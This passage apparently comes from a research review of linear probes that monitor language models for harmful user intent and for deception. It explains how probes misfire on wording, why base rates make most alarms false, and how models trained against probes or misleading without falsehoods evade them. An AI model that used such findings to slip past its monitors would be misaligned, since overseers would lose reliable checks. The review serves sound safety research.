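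Single words can mislead probes too. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that mistook talk about game strategy for harmful intent.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether probes could distinguish between paired requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. A pair might contrast adapting a malicious program for an attack with analysing it for an authorised investigation. The main probes used the direction from the average activations for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

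The probes' AUROC was 0.996–0.999 across five models on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, but fell to 0.701–0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. On these pairs, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests, but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

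Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 1.2% of the requests in XSTest, a standard collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of the same requests. Schwarz's results show that a probe can pass this test and still block most legitimate work on a dangerous subject.

Training on matched pairs raised AUROC substantially, to 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models Schwarz tested this way. The activations therefore distinguish what people ask for, even when the topic is the same. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 0.955 with the same training, so most of the difference could be detected from the wording alone.

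Even this better probe detects the request, not the purpose behind it, because Schwarz labelled what each person asked for. It can't distinguish a hired security tester from a thief who sends the same message, so Schwarz suggests that overseers also use verified evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user owns the system or has permission to test it.

### One harmful request in 10,000

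Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The probability that a flagged request is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx0.0089$$

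so the probe is right in under 1% of its alarms. With the selected Gemini probe's rates for short attacks and ordinary coding requests, the figure would be about 1.3%.

For half of its alarms to be right, the probe could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 11,000. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, an overseer would have to run it on roughly 33,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. Schwarz tested 250 harmless requests from XSTest, and even a probe that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag 1.5% of harmless requests overall.

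A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it checks the 10,089 flagged requests, again catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. That leaves 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if the second monitor reacts to the same alarming words as the first and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless requests, about 2,000 remain and only 4% of the alarms are correct.

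A probe's result can justify spending more computation on a request, but it is weak grounds for automatically blocking a user or accusing them of anything.

### Finding where to probe

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer and tokens it reads. Researchers usually choose these by training many probes. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one can predict where a probe will work without training any.

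Their method builds on a 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues about verbalizable representations, which are patterns of activation that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues find them with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, directly to a middle layer. This often gives unclear results, because middle layers encode information differently from the last one. The J-lens first estimates how small changes to a middle layer's activations would change the last layer. It averages these effects over many texts and positions to get a matrix $\bar J_l$ for layer l, and uses the matrix to translate an activation vector a into the last layer's terms:

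$$\text{JLens}_l(a)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\bar J_l a\right)$$

The matrix $W_U$ produces token scores, which yield a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these representations as a global workspace, a shared store of information that different parts of the model can use.

Dimofte and colleagues choose a set of words V related to the variable of interest and add up their probabilities. The logarithm of the total is the loudness:

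$$\text{loudness}(a)=\log\sum_{v\in V}\text{JLens}_l(a)_v$$

For example, if the J-lens gives "left" a probability of 0.30, "right" 0.20 and "up" 0.05, the total is 0.55 and the loudness is −0.60. Swapping the figures for "left" and "right" would not change the loudness. Loudness measures how strongly an activation relates to directions in general, so a researcher still needs a probe to identify which direction the model represents.

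They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models reasoned about moves on a grid, using Arghal and colleagues' setting. Linear probes predicted the move each model would choose if it had to stop reasoning at that point. To separate the effect of token choice from that of probe training, they also trained probes on random tokens and tested them on both loud and random ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, these probes were 75.1% accurate on the loudest tokens and 65.5% on random ones. In Qwen, they were 43.2% and 34.7% accurate. Guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was still higher on loud tokens after direction words and their neighbours were removed, so the probes weren't simply detecting words like "left" in the text.

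Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was among the best, but it wasn't clearly better than a middle layer. The J-lens alone was also a poor substitute for a probe. Picking the direction word with the highest probability at the loudest layer gave the right move only 26.6% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% in Qwen.

One of their tests comes closer to probing for a goal. Linear probes trained on loud tokens predicted whether the goal square was to the left or right of the agent. In GPT-OSS-20B, their accuracy rose from 60% on the quietest tenth of tokens to 91% on the loudest tenth. But the side the goal is on usually matches the next move, so the probes may have detected the model's planned move instead. The prompt also stated the goal, as in Arghal and colleagues' experiments.

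Nobody appears to have tested loudness on a user's intention. An overseer looking for refund requests could read the probe where words such as "refund" and "money back" are loudest. A concealed purpose, such as theft, would be harder to find this way. If the model has no reason to mention theft, words about it may not be loud even if the model's activations contain some evidence of the user's purpose.

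### The lie-detector objection

A probe can be accurate on a test set without detecting what its name suggests. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) raises this objection to probes meant to reveal whether a model itself treats a statement as true. Its main evidence comes from testing the probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

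The probes were only 37–41% accurate on negated scientific statements, which is worse than guessing, so the word "not" seems to have had too little effect on their output. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that coincided with truth in the training sentences.

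"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" accepts that more varied examples would probably produce better probes. Its more basic objection is that a probe trained on labels can learn any feature that matches the labels, and the result is hard to check independently. Asking the model isn't a reliable check, because its answer only has to suit the conversation. However, the paper rejects the argument that language models can't have anything like beliefs, and says that whether they do is a question for experiments.

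One reply is that better methods can solve the problem. McKenzie and colleagues cite later studies in which probes for truth and deception worked on new kinds of data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) blame the problem on three mistaken assumptions in earlier work and propose a probe that allows more than two categories and estimates its own uncertainty.

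More recent tests mostly support the objection. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that probes detected lies better in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But the probes' performance dropped sharply on models that Cooney had trained to hide what they treated as true. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe uninformative, which is one reason *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends combining such readouts with other checks.

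Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Similarly, a thief can ask a series of questions that are each harmless on their own.

A probe can work as a first-stage filter without revealing what a model represents, as long as it catches enough harmful requests and raises few enough false alarms. The overseer can measure both rates on real traffic. Those rates are weaker grounds for trusting the probe on a new kind of request, where it may fail without warning if it relies on a coincidence in its training data.

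Probes for people's intentions have one advantage over probes for what a model treats as true, because researchers can sometimes know the right answer independently. They could ask some participants to seek a refund and others a replacement, then train a probe on the participants' messages. The equivalent of Levinstein and Herrmann's test would include messages such as "I don't want a refund, I want a kettle that works". A probe that classified this message as a refund request would be detecting the word "refund" rather than the participant's intention.
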